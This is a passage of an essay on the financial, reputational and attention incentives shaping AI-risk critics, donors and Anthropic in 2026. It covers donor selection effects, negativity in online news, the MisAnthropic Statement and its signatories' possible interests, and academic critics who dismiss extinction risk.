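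Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX later bought $500 million of the company's non-voting shares, and Musk has a competing AI developer. So the people who paid for much of the pessimism about alignment also stood to profit from AI. If governments adopted the prohibition that FLI wants, Tallinn's shares would presumably lose much of their value.

Tallinn's rough policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. Critics often tell him this is hypocritical. He thinks they are wrong to imply that AI wouldn't be built without his money. But he concedes that the criticism is fair if you judge the policy by what happens when everyone who reasons like him follows it, because their combined money could matter even if his alone doesn't.

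### Donors want problems that are urgent and solvable

Donors with many causes to choose from tend to pick urgent ones, so groups that call the danger urgent raise more money, hire more people and publish more, even if nobody exaggerates. In an invented example, 50 researchers think the risk of catastrophe is 5% and another 50 think it is 40%. If donors fund 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, the average estimate among funded researchers is 33%, compared with 22.5% among all 100. This can happen simply because donors prefer to support people who share their worry.

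Incentives could add to the selection effect. A director who has become less worried might put off saying so until after the next grant decision, or might check the encouraging evidence one more time. If this explained much of the critics' pessimism, groups with large reserves should sound calmer than groups that have to raise money every year. FLI and MIRI don't fit that pattern. Buterin's gift could have supported FLI for years without another donation, and MIRI went six years without a fundraiser, yet both became more insistent over that time. These cases don't rule out selection, though, since donors chose both groups for what they believed.

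Presenting a problem as hopeless also hurts fundraising. Coefficient Giving says it looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and a hopeless problem is not tractable. A group that puts the risk at 20% and knows a way to reduce it has a better pitch than one that puts it at 99% and knows of nothing that would help. Outside critics therefore have an incentive to express moderate hope, close to the one that a safety team faces inside a company.

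MIRI seems to have given up some of this advantage. In early 2024 it said that alignment research, its main work for two decades, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it shifted to campaigning for an international halt. Donors can fund that campaign too. But if MIRI had been choosing its views to please funders who liked technical research, it would probably have kept saying that such research might work.

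### Anthropic's staff as the next donors

Anthropic's IPO may change who funds the field. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will become millionaires, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

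The value of the pledge depends on the share price. When Anthropic's market value fell from $1.5 trillion towards $1 trillion, the founders' $112 billion became roughly $75 billion. A charity that hopes for some of this money benefits when Anthropic does well, whatever its opinion of the company.

According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), donations from Anthropic employees could favor some groups over others without anyone applying pressure. Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as those that evaluate models or do alignment research useful for its products, are well placed to receive the money. PauseAI, and perhaps MIRI and FLI, probably won't get much, because their work implies that Anthropic should slow down or stop. The post also raises the objection that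 thousands of employees may not give as a bloc. Some of them signed the July letter on slowing down, and a few might well fund a campaign against their employer.

Anthropic pays for some outside advocacy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) covers its gift to Public First, which backs congressional candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, a rival group that prefers lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million this year.

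Dependence on one rich donor has hurt the field before. FTX's charitable arm promised grants to many nonprofits, and when the exchange collapsed in 2022, those relying on the grants ran short of money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares. This makes the employees' donations safer for recipients, but not a source of greater independence. By the end of 2027, public grant records should show whether groups calling for a halt received any of this money.

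### How much further alarm travels

Critics also compete for attention, and negative news has an advantage. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 experiments run by the website Upworthy, which wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to different visitors at random. People saw the roughly 105,000 versions more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words reduced it.

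That is a small effect. Of 10,000 people shown an average headline, about 154 would click on it, and one more negative word would bring in three or four more. The effect might grow as a message spreads. If a claim passes through ten outlets, and each is 2.3% more likely to repeat the darker version, that version is about 26% more likely to be repeated by all ten. But Robertson and colleagues measured clicks on one website between 2013 and 2015, not sharing. They also found that words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing fear slightly reduced them. A warning about extinction mostly expresses fear, so the study is weaker support than people usually assume for the idea that predicting doom attracts an audience.

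It also can't explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached so many more people than Jan Leike's, which was also negative. The summer's break-ins, the approaching flotation and a newspaper exclusive probably brought Coxon's post more readers than his choice of words did.

Attention probably has more effect on which critics the public hears than on what each critic believes. A researcher who expects everyone to die makes a better story than one who thinks the outlook is unclear, so a reporter who can quote either has reason to choose the first. The public then gets a darker picture of critics' opinions than a survey of them would give. Reporters have interests as well. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and writes that AI companies are flawed messengers on this subject but that people should take their warnings seriously.

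### When the danger shrinks

An organisation founded to fight a danger hires people who believe in that danger and raises money from donors who worry about it. Its leaders build their reputations on having seen it first. If the danger shrinks, the staff have strong reasons to look for flaws in the evidence that it has. Leaders who accept the evidence must tell donors that their money is less needed and staff that their jobs are too, so it is usually easier for them to find a new danger than to close the organisation.

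After the polio vaccine succeeded in 1955, the American charity now called the March of Dimes accepted the victory and took up birth defects in 1958. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by scientists who feared nuclear war, has moved its Doomsday Clock away from midnight eight times. In 1991 it set the clock at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been. Organisations founded to fight a threat can therefore announce good news, at least when the evidence is as clear as falling polio cases or a signed arms treaty. Alignment has no evidence that clear, which leaves more room for a group to go on believing what suits it.

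AI risk organisations have changed their positions, mostly by becoming more alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible, then concluded that it would be dangerous by default and reversed the organisation's mission. FLI's demands have also grown, from a pause to a prohibition. Either the tendency of organisations to hold on to their missions or two years of rapid progress in AI could explain FLI's shift.

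The closest example in the other direction is the AI Futures Project, which became well known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world around 2027. In December 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, even though the later date made its story somewhat less dramatic. But this was a forecast about timing, not a claim that alignment was any easier.

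No prominent campaign group appears to have announced that alignment is going better than it feared, although individuals such as David Dalrymple have. If a group had a 10% chance of making such an announcement when alignment was on track and a 1% chance when it wasn't, a listener who started with a 30% chance that alignment was on track should lower it only to 28% on hearing nothing. The more strongly a group's mission commits it to its view, the less evidence its persistence provides, and the more an announcement of good news would provide.

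### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

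Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement on Anthropic. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had joined "a rare coalition". A few days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the CAIS newsletter that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The press release's description isn't false, but it makes the effort sound more spontaneous than it was.

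The coalition is unusually broad, and many of its members have something to gain if people trust Anthropic less:

| Signatories | Possible interest |
|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks (CAIS), Nate Soares (MIRI), Max Tegmark (FLI), Holly Elmore (PauseAI US) | Their organisations raise money to reduce the danger that Anthropic says it is managing |
| Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face), Joseph Jacks (OSS Capital) | They do business in open AI or software, and Anthropic has warned policymakers about open-weight models |
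| Igor Babuschkin (River AI, formerly xAI), George Hotz (the tiny corp), Guillaume Verdon (Extropic) | They run technology companies of their own |
| Mary Rasenberger (Authors Guild) | Her members are in dispute with AI developers over copyright |
| Peter Scholze, James Maynard, David Mumford (Fields medallists) | No obvious financial one |

Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has also advised Musk's xAI on safety, for a salary of $1 a year and no shares. That removes the financial motive, but he still had a working relationship with one of Anthropic's rivals.

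He points out that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, while Elmore wants it paused. But both have an interest in a weaker Anthropic, Verdon because the company asks for regulation and Elmore because it builds frontier models, so their agreement is less convincing evidence than agreement between opponents normally is.

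The statement is also about company conduct rather than alignment. It attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so people can sign it whether or not they believe the warning. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of runaway AI, signed it. So did the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought too many of its questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The thousand signatures therefore don't show how many signers think alignment is off track.

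Its charges vary in quality. Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitments to pause, but "quietly" is unfair, since it published the new policy and Holden Karnofsky wrote a long public defence of it. The charge about regulation is harder to settle. Anthropic backed the stricter of two bills in Massachusetts, but it also drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would have overridden a lot of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

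### Why former allies turned on Anthropic

On the day of the flotation, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and for most of its history it counted that community among its closest allies. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, now tells Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded a firm that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and its benchmarks would be in more demand if nobody trusted the companies' own.

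Adler's remark does not necessarily imply that Anthropic is careless. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, it is the most likely to build the first dangerous superintelligence even if it is also the most careful. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic is still trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

Campaigners for a pause have a tactical reason to attack the AI company with the best reputation. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore calls Anthropic perhaps not the most evil AI company but "the most insidious", because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. If she is right that nobody knows this to be true, Anthropic's reassurance does more to prevent a pause than a reckless competitor's boasting would. But someone who reasons this way will criticise Anthropic most harshly even if its models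 are the best aligned, so the harshness of the criticism is poor evidence of how well aligned they are.

Some of these critics hurt their chances of funding by breaking with Anthropic when its founders and staff were about to become some of the largest donors in the world, and some lost friends or access over it. This is decent evidence that they mean what they say. The evidence is weaker for groups like PauseAI, which had little hope of getting that money anyway.

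### What critics could have earned, and what they believed first

When questioned about their motives, critics often point to their pay, since joining a group that wants to stop AI is a poor way to get rich from it. A machine learning researcher at a nonprofit could probably earn several times as much at a frontier developer, with shares that might be worth millions. Nate Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014.

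This is a good reply to the accusation that critics are motivated by money, at least for people with skills that the companies want. It is weaker for writers and organisers, whom the companies aren't competing to hire. It also leaves out rewards other than money. A modestly paid critic may have a bestselling book, an invitation to testify to Congress and the respect of friends who share the worry, and would risk all of those by concluding that things were going fairly well.

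Critics also reply that their views came before the funding. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, when almost nobody would pay him to. So funding didn't create his view, just as selling Claude didn't create Dario Amodei's. But in both cases money determined whose early beliefs gained an organisation's backing, and it made those beliefs harder to give up.

### Critics who think extinction is the wrong worry

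Some academics reject both the companies' warnings and the campaigners'. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this view. They found that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey.

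O'Donovan and colleagues also advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology while having political or financial stakes in it. This sensible advice applies to their own respondents too, three quarters of whom said their jobs mostly involve AI. It also applies to scholars of technology and society, because their expertise matters most if AI's problems are social and already here, whereas governments will want engineers and diplomats instead if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

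Researchers in AI ethics have a more direct conflict with safety philanthropy, because the two fields compete for grants and regulators' attention. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, of Hugging Face, complains that AI Impacts left out the leading AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have answered differently. Katja Grace replied to those who suspected the survey's effective altruist funders of influencing it that she could hardly prevent the criticism without denouncing effective altruism. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

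Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction, and he thought such speculation distracted from urgent problems. The first objection is fair regardless of who funds him. Grace answers that the different worries together give reason for care, and that at least one survey should ask about extinction.

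Ethics researchers can criticize Anthropic as harshly as the campaigners do, but for nearly the opposite reason. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now. People have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. Whether Anthropic deserves Khlaaf's criticism does not depend on its progress in aligning superintelligence.

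Yann LeCun has the clearest financial interest among the unworried critics. His company, AMI Labs, is developing AI that learns how the physical world works, because he thinks language models are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. If language models are close to superintelligence, his investors have backed the wrong technology. Strict safety rules could also burden his company before it has much to sell. But he was just as dismissive in 2019, years before he founded AMI Labs, when he co-wrote an article telling readers not to fear the Terminator. He already worked for Meta then, so, like Leike, he has no recent record of views expressed without a stake in an AI company.
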